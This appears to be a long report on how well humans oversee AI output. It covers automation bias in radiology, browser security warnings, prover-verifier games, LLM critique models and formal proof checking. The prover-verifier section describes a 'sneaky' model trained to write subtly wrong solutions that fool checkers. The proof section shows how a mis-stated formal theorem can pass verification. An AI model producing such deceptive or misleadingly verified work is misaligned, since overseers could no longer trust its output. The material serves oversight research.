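*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined whether hospitals could predict which radiologists AI would help, and so give it only to them. The study had 140 radiologists perform 15 diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and radiologists who were less accurate on their own didn't consistently gain more. Whether the AI was right mattered much more, because its errors made the radiologists' diagnoses worse.

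This is compatible with the mammography experiment. Dratsch and colleagues measured how well people resisted deliberate errors, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of a real system, including the cases where it was right. An experienced radiologist may resist bad advice better but have less to learn from good advice. In practice, a hospital can't use seniority to decide who should work with AI.

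Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their training had gone well beyond a warning about automation bias, but the bad advice still made their diagnoses worse. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented some errors.

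Professionals can still benefit from working with AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, more than 100,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that most needed only one human reader. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial tested the whole arrangement, including which cases got a second reader. It did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, so results could have improved overall even if radiologists were poor at noticing them.

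### Disagreeing with a score without stopping it

In the EduPanel study of teaching videos, Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if an expert rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. By that measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The 77% in the first section is higher because it measures sensitivity rather than the share of errors caught.

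Experts caught bigger errors more often, but still missed many of the biggest. They caught 29% of the errors that changed the AI's score by two points, 41% of those that changed it by three and 55% of those that changed it by four. On a five-point scale, a four-point error turns the worst score into the best or the reverse. Some of the misses were neutral ratings of 3, so the experts hadn't necessarily endorsed the false score.

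The experts gave their own scores before they saw the AI's, then had the chance to revise them. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their own rating.

That is partly reassuring, because an expert who has already given a sensible score should leave it alone when they see a false one. But it also means we can tell very little from an expert's revisions about whether they noticed the AI's error. To protect people, an expert would have to remove the false score or send it to somebody else, which the study didn't include. An expert who privately rated a false score 2 out of 5 and moved on would not have protected anyone in a school that published the AI's scores.

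The study also illustrates that someone can be called an expert without knowing enough to catch an error. The 12 participants had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience, qualifications that would probably look adequate on a form. One video about cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first rated it, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI flagged the mistake. People with teaching experience don't necessarily know biology, so a deployer who wanted to catch this kind of error would need a checker who knew the subject.

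### What happens to skill when AI does the work

Even a good checker might get worse with time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

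The doctors were experienced, so a few months of working with AI may have eroded a skill they had practised for years. But the study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The study also measured how well doctors found growths on their own, which isn't quite the same as how well they would catch an AI's mistakes. The two are probably related, since a doctor has to find a growth to notice that the AI missed it.

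The result does not fit well with Osano's argument about mathematics students. Calculators did not cause the collapse in understanding that many teachers feared, which Osano attributes to students learning the basic skills first and to calculators doing only a limited part of the work. Generative AI can attempt all of it, so Osano recommends that students learn to construct a solution before they delegate it. The Polish doctors had learned the skill before they used AI, and the AI did only one job, but their performance still fell. Perhaps searching a moving image depends more on constant practice than understanding an integral does. Osano has no data on whether skills decay, and says it is an open question whether people need to construct solutions before they delegate them.

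Trainees who work with AI from their first day may never build the skill that older radiologists risk losing. They might then do as poorly as the inexperienced group in the mammography experiment, who were right less than 20% of the time when the AI was wrong.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

As AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed this in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

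Radiologists most likely raise their threshold for flagging a scan when almost every scan is healthy, and so dismiss some real cancers along with the harmless shadows. The cancers hadn't become harder to see, because the images were the same.

A better AI can still be safer overall when its checker catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the checker's catch rate falls from 88% to 70%, as it did in the clinic. Out of 1,000 outputs, the number of errors that get past the checker falls from 12 to three. But the checker now stops only seven errors, down from 88. An organisation that keeps the same staff and assumes they still catch 88% will overestimate its protection. The catch rate could fall further if the remaining errors are the subtle ones.

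### Auditing the overseers

Since qualifications don't establish how well someone checks, a deployer could measure it. The most direct method is to plant errors in normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Planted errors also give people practice at finding something they might otherwise not see for months.

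Estimating one reviewer's catch rate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Planting more would narrow the range, but planting them quickly makes errors common, which probably makes the reviewer more alert than usual. A reliable estimate for one person can therefore take months. Someone also has to keep planted errors out of patients' records. Auditing a whole department requires fewer planted errors per person, but it can't identify which reviewer needs help.

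Rejection and correction rates are much easier to collect, since the software can record them automatically. But they are as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. In the EduPanel study, a manager who saw only the revisions would have learned that experts changed about 18% of their scores, but almost nothing about when the AI had been wrong. If the employer rewards rejections, reviewers can also just reject more. The rates are more useful when several reviewers see similar cases, because the employer can then look more closely at a reviewer who rejects far fewer than the others.

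Comparing decisions with what happened afterwards is better still. Breast screening programmes can look back at the earlier scans of women who develop cancer between appointments. A company that screens job applicants usually can't make this kind of comparison, because it never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

A very short review time is good evidence that a check failed, since a reviewer who approves a ten-page report in four seconds can't have read it. A long review time is only weak evidence that the check succeeded. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes researching each answer and still did no better than if they had accepted them all. Reviewers could also easily meet a minimum review time by leaving the report open without reading it.

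The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they control the logs. Auditors could use these logs, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to calculate from them how often an overseer was right.

Before measuring individuals, Gaube and colleagues suggest documenting the whole oversight arrangement, including who monitors what, when they should intervene and whether they have the time and power to do so. They also distinguish a radiologist who corrects single reports from a clinical safety officer who looks for patterns across many. This distinction could prevent an audit from blaming a radiologist for errors that only someone looking at months of data could see. The documentation describes how oversight should work, so a test is still needed to check whether it works that way in practice.

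### Should overseers need a licence?

Licensing the people who oversee high-risk AI would settle the question of competence that the Act leaves open. Patients and job applicants can't assess the person checking the AI, and their protection shouldn't depend on whether an employer chose someone cheap. Inspectors could check for a licence, which would be more meaningful evidence than an organisational chart. Licensing could also strengthen the overseer's authority, since a professional who can lose their licence for approving bad outputs has a strong reason to resist a manager who wants faster approvals.

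But radiologists already need years of training and a licence to practise medicine, and neither prevented the results in the mammography experiment. Licensing usually tests what someone knows on one day, not how they perform at the end of a shift or after a year in which the AI has done most of the searching. It is also a poor measure of how well someone knows a particular tool, whose typical errors may change with the next update. Requiring licences could even make oversight worse if it left fewer overseers, each with more cases to review.

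A licence can also protect an employer more than the public. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A hospital that gives a licensed radiologist ten seconds per scan could still cite the licence in its defence when something goes wrong.

A narrower certificate seems more promising. It would cover one kind of task with one tool, require the holder to catch planted errors while working at a realistic pace, and expire unless the holder passed again. Airlines do much the same with pilots, who return to the simulator to practise failures they may never meet in flight. Employers should also have to show that overseers have enough time and can stop the system without asking permission. This would cost more than a training course, so it makes sense mainly where a missed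 error could do serious and permanent harm. If qualified people with enough time still miss most of the planted errors, the organisation needs a different safeguard, because hiring more people like them is unlikely to help.

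## Browser security: moving the check from the user to the software

Almost all web users have had to judge whether a connection was safe, but few knew how. Browser makers first tried to help users with this check, then moved most of it into software.

An encrypted connection, shown by "https" at the start of a web address, stops anyone between the user and the website from reading or changing what they exchange. The browser also checks the site's certificate against a list of authorities it trusts, to confirm that the server belongs to the address the user is visiting. Neither the encryption nor the certificate shows that the people who run the site are honest.

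### What people thought the padlock meant

For years browsers marked encrypted connections with a padlock and left users to interpret it. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 Chrome users in the United States what the padlock meant (*It builds trust with the customers*). Only 11% chose just the correct meaning, that the connection was secure. Another 59% chose that along with other meanings, such as that the site would respect their privacy, and 30% chose only wrong meanings.

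The misunderstanding seemed to affect decisions. When shown a picture of an unfamiliar online shop, 74% of participants who saw a padlock said they would probably go ahead with an order, compared with 50% of those who saw no icon. Participants were asked to think about security, so the survey probably overstates how much people notice padlocks when they are shopping. But anyone who did rely on the padlock could easily trust a fraudulent shop, since most phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, also use encryption. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, the FBI advised people in 2019 not to trust a site just because it had a padlock. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in version 117, released in 2023.

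### The company name nobody missed

Browsers also showed a company's name beside the web address if the company had proved its legal identity to a certificate authority, a process that could take weeks. A customer could in principle spot a fake PayPal page because "PayPal, Inc." was missing.

For *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues hid this indicator from 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still had it. To the first group, a company's real site looked just like a perfect imitation without the company's certificate, so users who relied on the indicator should have become more cautious. The first group submitted forms at almost exactly the same rate as the second, and accepted Chrome's offer to fill in their card details 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% in the second group. Of the 20 most visited sites with such certificates,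 only one had a clear drop in visits.

The company name could also mislead people who did read it. The finance site mint.com displayed its owner's name, "Intuit Inc.", and an attacker could register a company with a familiar name in another country. To test whether people would notice, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people a PayPal or HSBC login page, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company's name. The wrong codes did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in.

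Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced in 2019 that they would remove the indicator. Callan (2019), of the certificate company Sectigo, objected in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* that browsers can't protect people's privacy without establishing who runs the sites those people visit. People do need to know who runs a site, but an indicator that hardly anyone uses doesn't help them find out.

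### What false warnings teach people

A browser's padlock icon protects only people who notice when it is missing. A full-page warning is much harder to overlook. Browsers show one when a site's certificate has expired, belongs to a different address or comes from an authority they don't trust. The user can usually leave or continue to the site.

For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what people did after more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 33.0% of Firefox's. Part of the gap arose because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. A person who often visited one badly configured site could therefore add many clicks to Chrome's total.

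People took malware and phishing warnings more seriously, continuing past only 7–23% of them. These warnings were almost always right, whereas many certificate warnings were false alarms. An earlier study found that harmless configuration mistakes triggered certificate warnings on about 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites. Chrome users continued past the most common type of certificate warning 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the rarer expired-certificate warnings. They also dismissed the common type faster. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, although some users may have correctly judged that nothing was wrong.

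Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users continued past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. People using Chrome's experimental daily version continued past 55% of malware warnings, compared with 23% for users of the ordinary version. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and someone's choice of software is only a rough guide to their skill. Still, it suggests that a safeguard can become less effective as users' skill increases, if skilled people are too confident that they can handle the danger.

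### Making the safe choice the easy one

Google then tried to write a warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced technical terms such as "certificate" with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. They also changed the layout. A bright blue button took the user back to safety, while the link for continuing appeared only after a click on "Advanced". They tested the wording and the layout separately, on users of Chrome's pre-release versions:

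| Wording | Layout | Share of warnings people obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the layout. When Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, the share of warnings people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the rise.

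People understood the danger only slightly better with the new wording. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With Chrome's old wording, 38% correctly chose a hacker reading the email over malware infecting the computer. With the new wording, 49% did, which is about what guessing would give.

The redesign therefore probably made people more willing to leave a site without making them better at recognising an attack. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings were real attacks. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of 100,000 warnings are real and people respond to real and false ones in the same way. Raising the share they obey from 37% to 62% stops 25 more attacks, but also turns people away from 24,975 more harmless connections. This may be worthwhile when the alternative is a stolen bank password, but reducing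 the number of false warnings would be better.

### Removing the choice

Browsers sometimes give the user no way to continue after a failed check. This happens when an attack is certainly under way, or when the site has committed to always using a valid encrypted connection. In 2013 Chrome had a built-in list of such sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. A failed check on one of these is much stronger evidence of an attack than a failed check on a neglected hobby site.

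Akhawe and Felt found that users could not override 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Even someone who clicked through every warning they could would therefore have been stopped by a fifth of Chrome's. These figures are shares of warnings, so they do not measure the share of attacks blocked.

The drawback is that a mistake by the site's owner locks everyone out, including users who know the problem is harmless. But it makes sense to put the pressure on the owner, who can fix the certificate, because a visitor can only guess what went wrong.

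Software can also remove a danger without involving the user. When a page tried to load a script from a site known to spread malware, Firefox blocked the script and displayed the rest of the page. Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which people might not believe if they trusted the site they were visiting. The share of malware warnings that people ignored ranged from 11% to 25% in Chrome, depending on the week, but barely changed in Firefox. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the reason was the difference in how the two browsers handled these scripts.

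### Encrypted connections by default

Chrome labelled sites without any encryption "Not Secure", but people can overlook the label, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). The label never appears if an unencrypted address immediately redirects to an encrypted one, even though an attacker could have hijacked the first connection.

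A warning before every unencrypted page would once have interrupted users too often. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 30–45% of page visits in Chrome used encryption in 2015, rising to 95–99% by around 2020. Google also contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic to get them to switch to encryption before the warnings began.

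In October 2026 Google announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, unless they have turned the feature off. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, describes how Google limits the interruptions. Chrome asks again about a site only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. It also exempts local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, which usually can't get a trusted certificate and which only someone on the same network could attack. In a given week, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning and fewer than 1% see three or more. This rarity should help people take the warning seriously, but the figures don't measure how many people turn back when they see it.

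### When the user knows something the software doesn't

Browser security now works best when the software handles the clear cases and the default is safe. The user has nothing to decide when a certificate is valid, or when a check fails on a site that allows no override. The browser should prompt the user only when they might have information it lacks. For example, an engineer may know that a warning comes from a test server they set up, and a traveller may know that they are on airport Wi-Fi and were about to log in to their bank account.

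Moving the check into the browser better protects the least skilled users without training them. A person who has never heard of certificates gets an encrypted connection wherever the site offers one, and the prominent button on a warning takes them away from the suspect site. Skill still helps in unclear cases, but much of the protection no longer depends on it.

Many warnings don't meet this standard. Someone who learns that a shop's certificate has expired usually has no idea why, so they have to make a decision without information that the browser also lacks. Users still have some useful judgment, though. In Felt and colleagues' survey, people rated an attack as more likely to succeed if they ignored a warning while banking than while watching films. This is roughly right, because banks are less likely to misconfigure their sites.

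Moving the check into software also makes everyone depend on the same software and certificate authorities. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' keys that use a cryptographic method called P-256. Sites that depend on such keys will trigger a full-page warning until their owners replace their certificates. Users benefit without knowing what P-256 is, but they may see many new warnings if owners are slow to act. Google has also had to respond to the compromise of private keys at eight authorities operated under the company eMudhra. Someone with such a key could sign false certificates that browsers would accept, and even an expert user would see nothing wrong.

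### Honest connections to dishonest sites

The largest limit of browser checks is that they check the connection more reliably than they check the people at the other end. A fraudster who registers a web address can get an ordinary certificate for it by proving control of the address. The browser then correctly shows that the connection is encrypted, even though it leads to the fraudster's site.

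Users still have to recognise the address, and better displays haven't helped much. Thompson and colleagues showed more than 1,000 people a Google login page at "accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com", an address that belongs to tinyurl.com. They tried several ways of drawing attention to the important part of the address, but none made a significant difference.

Browsers can warn users about fraudulent sites by checking lists of known ones. These lists work well for sites that somebody has already found, but a new site may not be listed yet. Browsers can't check a site's honesty the way they check its certificate, because a server can't prove honesty with a cryptographic key.

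### Which AI checks could follow the same path?

The closest equivalent in AI is the signature on a picture's Content Credentials, which software can verify exactly. But most genuine pictures still lack credentials, so warning about every picture without them would be as impractical as browser warnings on every unencrypted site were in 2015. Such a warning could become useful if cameras, editing software and social networks all preserved credentials, just as most websites now use encryption.

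Only some of the conditions that helped browsers apply to an agent's commands. Software can stop an agent from changing files outside a project or contacting unapproved servers, without offering an override. But fixed rules like these can't determine what the user wanted, and automatic command review also has to guess. When the agent does ask, a prominent "refuse" button would probably stop more harmful commands, but it would disrupt users more than the blue button in Chrome does. Refusing a harmless command may stop the work the user asked for, whereas someone who leaves a suspicious website can often find another.

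There is usually no exact test that software could run on a debate, a medical diagnosis or a rating of two answers. Another AI model could make the judgement, but it would make mistakes too. The safe default may also be unclear. Sending every doubtful mammogram for further tests would catch more cancers, but it would also put many healthy women through biopsies.

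## Making AI work easier to check

Software that can't do a whole check may still make it easier for a person. A developer can train an AI to write solutions that are simple to follow, give the checker a second AI's list of possible faults, or have the AI write its argument as a formal proof that a program can verify. A person still makes the final decision in each case, but the skill required is very different.

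### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its work harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The model got more answers right, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

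The researchers' remedy was a prover-verifier game, adapted from a 2021 proposal. The prover is a strong model that writes solutions. The verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The game needs problems with known answers, and each round has three steps:

1. The developer trains the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
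2. The prover writes solutions in either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The developer adds the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training examples for the next round.

A trick that works in one round should therefore fail in the next. The game is designed to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. Real models achieve both only approximately.

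The verifier stands in for a person, so the important test was whether people benefited too. Seventy-five contractors took part, and the researchers collected almost 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's. However, Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors who had done no better than chance. That is normal practice, but a safeguard for unskilled checkers most needs to help people like these.

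Training the model to be legible also improved its accuracy only about half as much as training it for correctness alone. It solved about 60% of the problems instead of 80%. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

The contractors in the main study saw mistakes by a prover trained to give correct solutions. Deliberate deception is harder to catch, as one problem given to the sneaky prover shows. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, which anyone who knows their times tables can spot. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, making Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in that solution is correct, so a checker has to compare it with the question to find the error.

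In a pilot with ten contractors, people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat tidiness as evidence that a solution is honest.

The verifier's size also mattered. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were again hard to read. The developer therefore has to choose a verifier that is weaker than the prover, but not too weak, to stand in for human readers. Even then, the developer can't assume that solutions suited to the verifier will suit every human reader.

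The legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model only to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions for a weak verifier without changing the answers. The first model solved 57.0% of test problems correctly, and the rewritten solutions were correct for 56.9%. A single model trained with a version of the original method got 22.3% right. The models were small, the problems were again school mathematics, and nobody tested whether people could check the rewritten solutions more accurately.

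Separating the two jobs also has drawbacks. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translator that keeps that answer produces a neat argument for it. The translation doesn't record how the solver reached its answer, so it may help a reader find errors but is little use for finding bad intent.

### Do stronger models write less usable reasoning?

Most models never play a prover-verifier game, so it matters whether their reasoning becomes harder to use as they improve. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 open models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The researchers gave a much weaker model the beginning of a strong model's reasoning, had it continue from there, and recorded whether it reached the right answer. They repeated this with longer and longer excerpts and averaged the results.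 A high score means the reasoning is useful to a reader who couldn't have produced it.

They report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and this score, and conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest. Their own rankings support a weaker conclusion. Here are the four most accurate and four least accurate models:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for usable reasoning, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
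| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

The average rank is 6 in both halves of the table. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.2, which could easily be chance. Capability and legibility don't seem related among these models, none of which is among today's strongest. The companies behind the leading closed models mostly show summaries of the models' reasoning, which the researchers couldn't fairly compare with full traces.

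The length of the reasoning explained its usefulness to the weak models better than accuracy did. Longer reasoning was generally more useful, probably because it skipped fewer steps. But human readers find long traces tiring and often misjudge how one step led to another, so a format that suits a weak AI reader may not suit a person. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test any people.

The researchers tested whether usable reasoning is also easier to check by having weak models judge whether traces were correct. In mathematics, the weak models' warnings were much more reliable for models with usable reasoning. In science, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. A reader can redo a calculation from the text but can't confirm a chemistry fact they don't know, however clearly it is written.

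Ordinary training alone is unlikely to make AI work easier to check. Roytburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how usable reasoning was and the scores from three reward models.

### Having a second model find the faults

Critiques could help when a checker can follow an answer but wouldn't spot what is wrong with it. A second model reads the question and the answer and lists possible faults. The checker then decides which objections are right and judges the answer. This works if confirming a fault takes less skill than finding it.

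*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a program that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its program tested whether the file's location started with "/safedir". An LLM critic wrote that somebody could get around this test by giving another folder a similar name. Few beginners would think of that, but once they have read the comment, they can see that "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

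*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which paid labellers looked for faults in summaries, some of which other labellers had deliberately written to mislead. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time when they could consult eight model-written critiques, compared with 27% without them. The critiques didn't noticeably lower the quality of the objections, since the labellers who had written the misleading summaries considered 71% valid with critiques and 73% without. But the labellers who looked for faults had plenty of practice at the task and came from the group that had supplied the model's training examples.

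McAleese and colleagues moved to a harder task, finding bugs that people had planted in code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. The two models also reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often.

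Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer false problems than it did, but more than reviewers working without help. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so CriticGPT did most of the searching and the reviewers mainly decided which comments to keep.

That job can be demanding. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, including many that weren't code. When it raised a problem, reviewers agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. This is impressive for answers that had already passed a check, but the other 76% of the time they weren't persuaded of a serious fault. A critic that raises more objections catches more bugs but also invents more, so asking for longer critiques partly lowers the threshold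 for objecting.

### Can novices tell a good critique from a bad one?

None of these studies gave novices a mixture of sound and unsound critiques and counted how many of each they accepted. Experiments with other kinds of AI help suggest that novices would struggle to judge a critique that depends on knowledge they lack.

Half of the freelancers who researched a model's answers for Recchia and colleagues also received six AI-written questions to guide their research on each answer. The questions didn't improve their accuracy or make them more sceptical of the wrong answers, and they made them slightly less confident in the right ones.

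When the AI's answer was wrong, subject experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. For questions the model had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%. The participants couldn't tell which questions to pursue, and several assumed the answer was right because they found nothing that contradicted it. One wrote that since nothing specifically disputed the AI's answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

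In an earlier experiment, the same team gave some participants an argument for each of the two possible answers, which is closer to a critique. Those participants scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who could only chat with the model. The opposing argument may have helped a little, but neither group scored higher than the model did on its own.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) gives some idea of how novices reason about AI feedback. Students received suggestions for a research proposal, some of them deliberately flawed, and had to justify accepting or rejecting each one. Those who accepted a flawed suggestion most often gave only a vague endorsement, and some repeated the AI's own argument for it. When a suggestion relied on a faulty inference, most of the students who rejected it identified the fault. But when a suggestion contained a fabrication, the most common reason for rejecting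 it was that the proposed theory contradicted the hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. These students made the right decision without noticing that the theory was invented, and might well have accepted an invented theory that fitted the hypothesis.

The way an assistant presents its findings also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They focused on 280 sentences that their AI fact checker was unsure about. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, while majority votes among unassisted people judged 71.3% correctly. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations that the AI had found helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

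As the workers gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A company that tests an assistant on new staff could therefore keep using it long after it has started to hinder them.

These results fit the conditions that Elasky and colleagues found for AI judges: the critic must be better than the judge, and the judge must verify the critic's claims. A novice can verify the objection about "/safedir2" by comparing two names, but not the claim that a surgeon would choose a different procedure. Critiques for novices should therefore include something to test, such as an input that makes the program fail or the exact sentence in a source that contradicts the answer.

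### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant removes the need for a person to judge the argument. A person or an AI writes a claim and the definitions of its terms in a formal language, then writes a proof in which every step must follow from definitions, accepted axioms or earlier results. The program checks each step against fixed rules and accepts the proof only if every step passes. It doesn't matter whether the author is honest, or whether the proof is a thousand pages long and no person understands it.

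In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) mention a system that turns ordinary proofs into formal ones for a proof assistant to check, and point out that the formal theorem may not match the original claim. The checker still has to read the claim, because the proof assistant verifies only the formal statement.

Suppose somebody asks an AI to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A correct formal statement would be that for *every* number N, there is a pair of twin primes larger than N. If the AI writes "for *some* number N" instead, the pair 5 and 7 is enough to prove the statement, since both are larger than 4. The proof-checking program would rightly accept the proof, and anyone who read only "proof verified" would believe the AI had proved something far harder.

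A reader who knows the notation could catch that change of one word. An error in a definition can be harder to spot. If the file defined "prime" as any odd number above 1, the statement about twin primes would look correct but be easy to prove. To trust the result, somebody has to check every definition the statement depends on and confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own. This usually takes much less reading than the proof would, but the checker must know both the subject and the formal language.

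Similar mistakes could make a proof about software worthless. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 30 − 50 equals 0. Suppose an AI writes a banking program and proves that no customer's balance can become negative. If the statement it proves represents balances as natural numbers, the proof would succeed even if the program let people withdraw more than they had.

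Several methods make the statement easier to check, and none requires following the original proof. A reader can try the statement on small cases, or ask for a formal proof of something that should be false, such as that a customer with £30 can withdraw £50. Another AI can translate the statement back into ordinary language, although it may describe what the author probably meant and overlook the mistake.

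### Random tests when there is no formal proof

Some claims can be checked with a quick test that catches errors with a known probability. Zhang and colleagues studied how a person could use such tests to review an AI's work without trusting its explanations. Their example is Freivalds' check for multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). The checker adds together a random set of columns from the claimed product. The checker then adds the matching columns of the second matrix, multiplies the first matrix by that sum, and compares the result with the sum from the claimed product. If the claimed product is wrong anywhere, the two differ at least half the time.

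Repeating the test makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a checker makes a mistake in 2% of tests, and each mistake produces the wrong verdict. With five tests, at most about 3% of false claims would pass, and about 90% of true claims would. With ten, the figures would be about 0.1% and 82%. The right number of tests depends on how reliable the checker is, and a tired or unskilled checker may do better with fewer.

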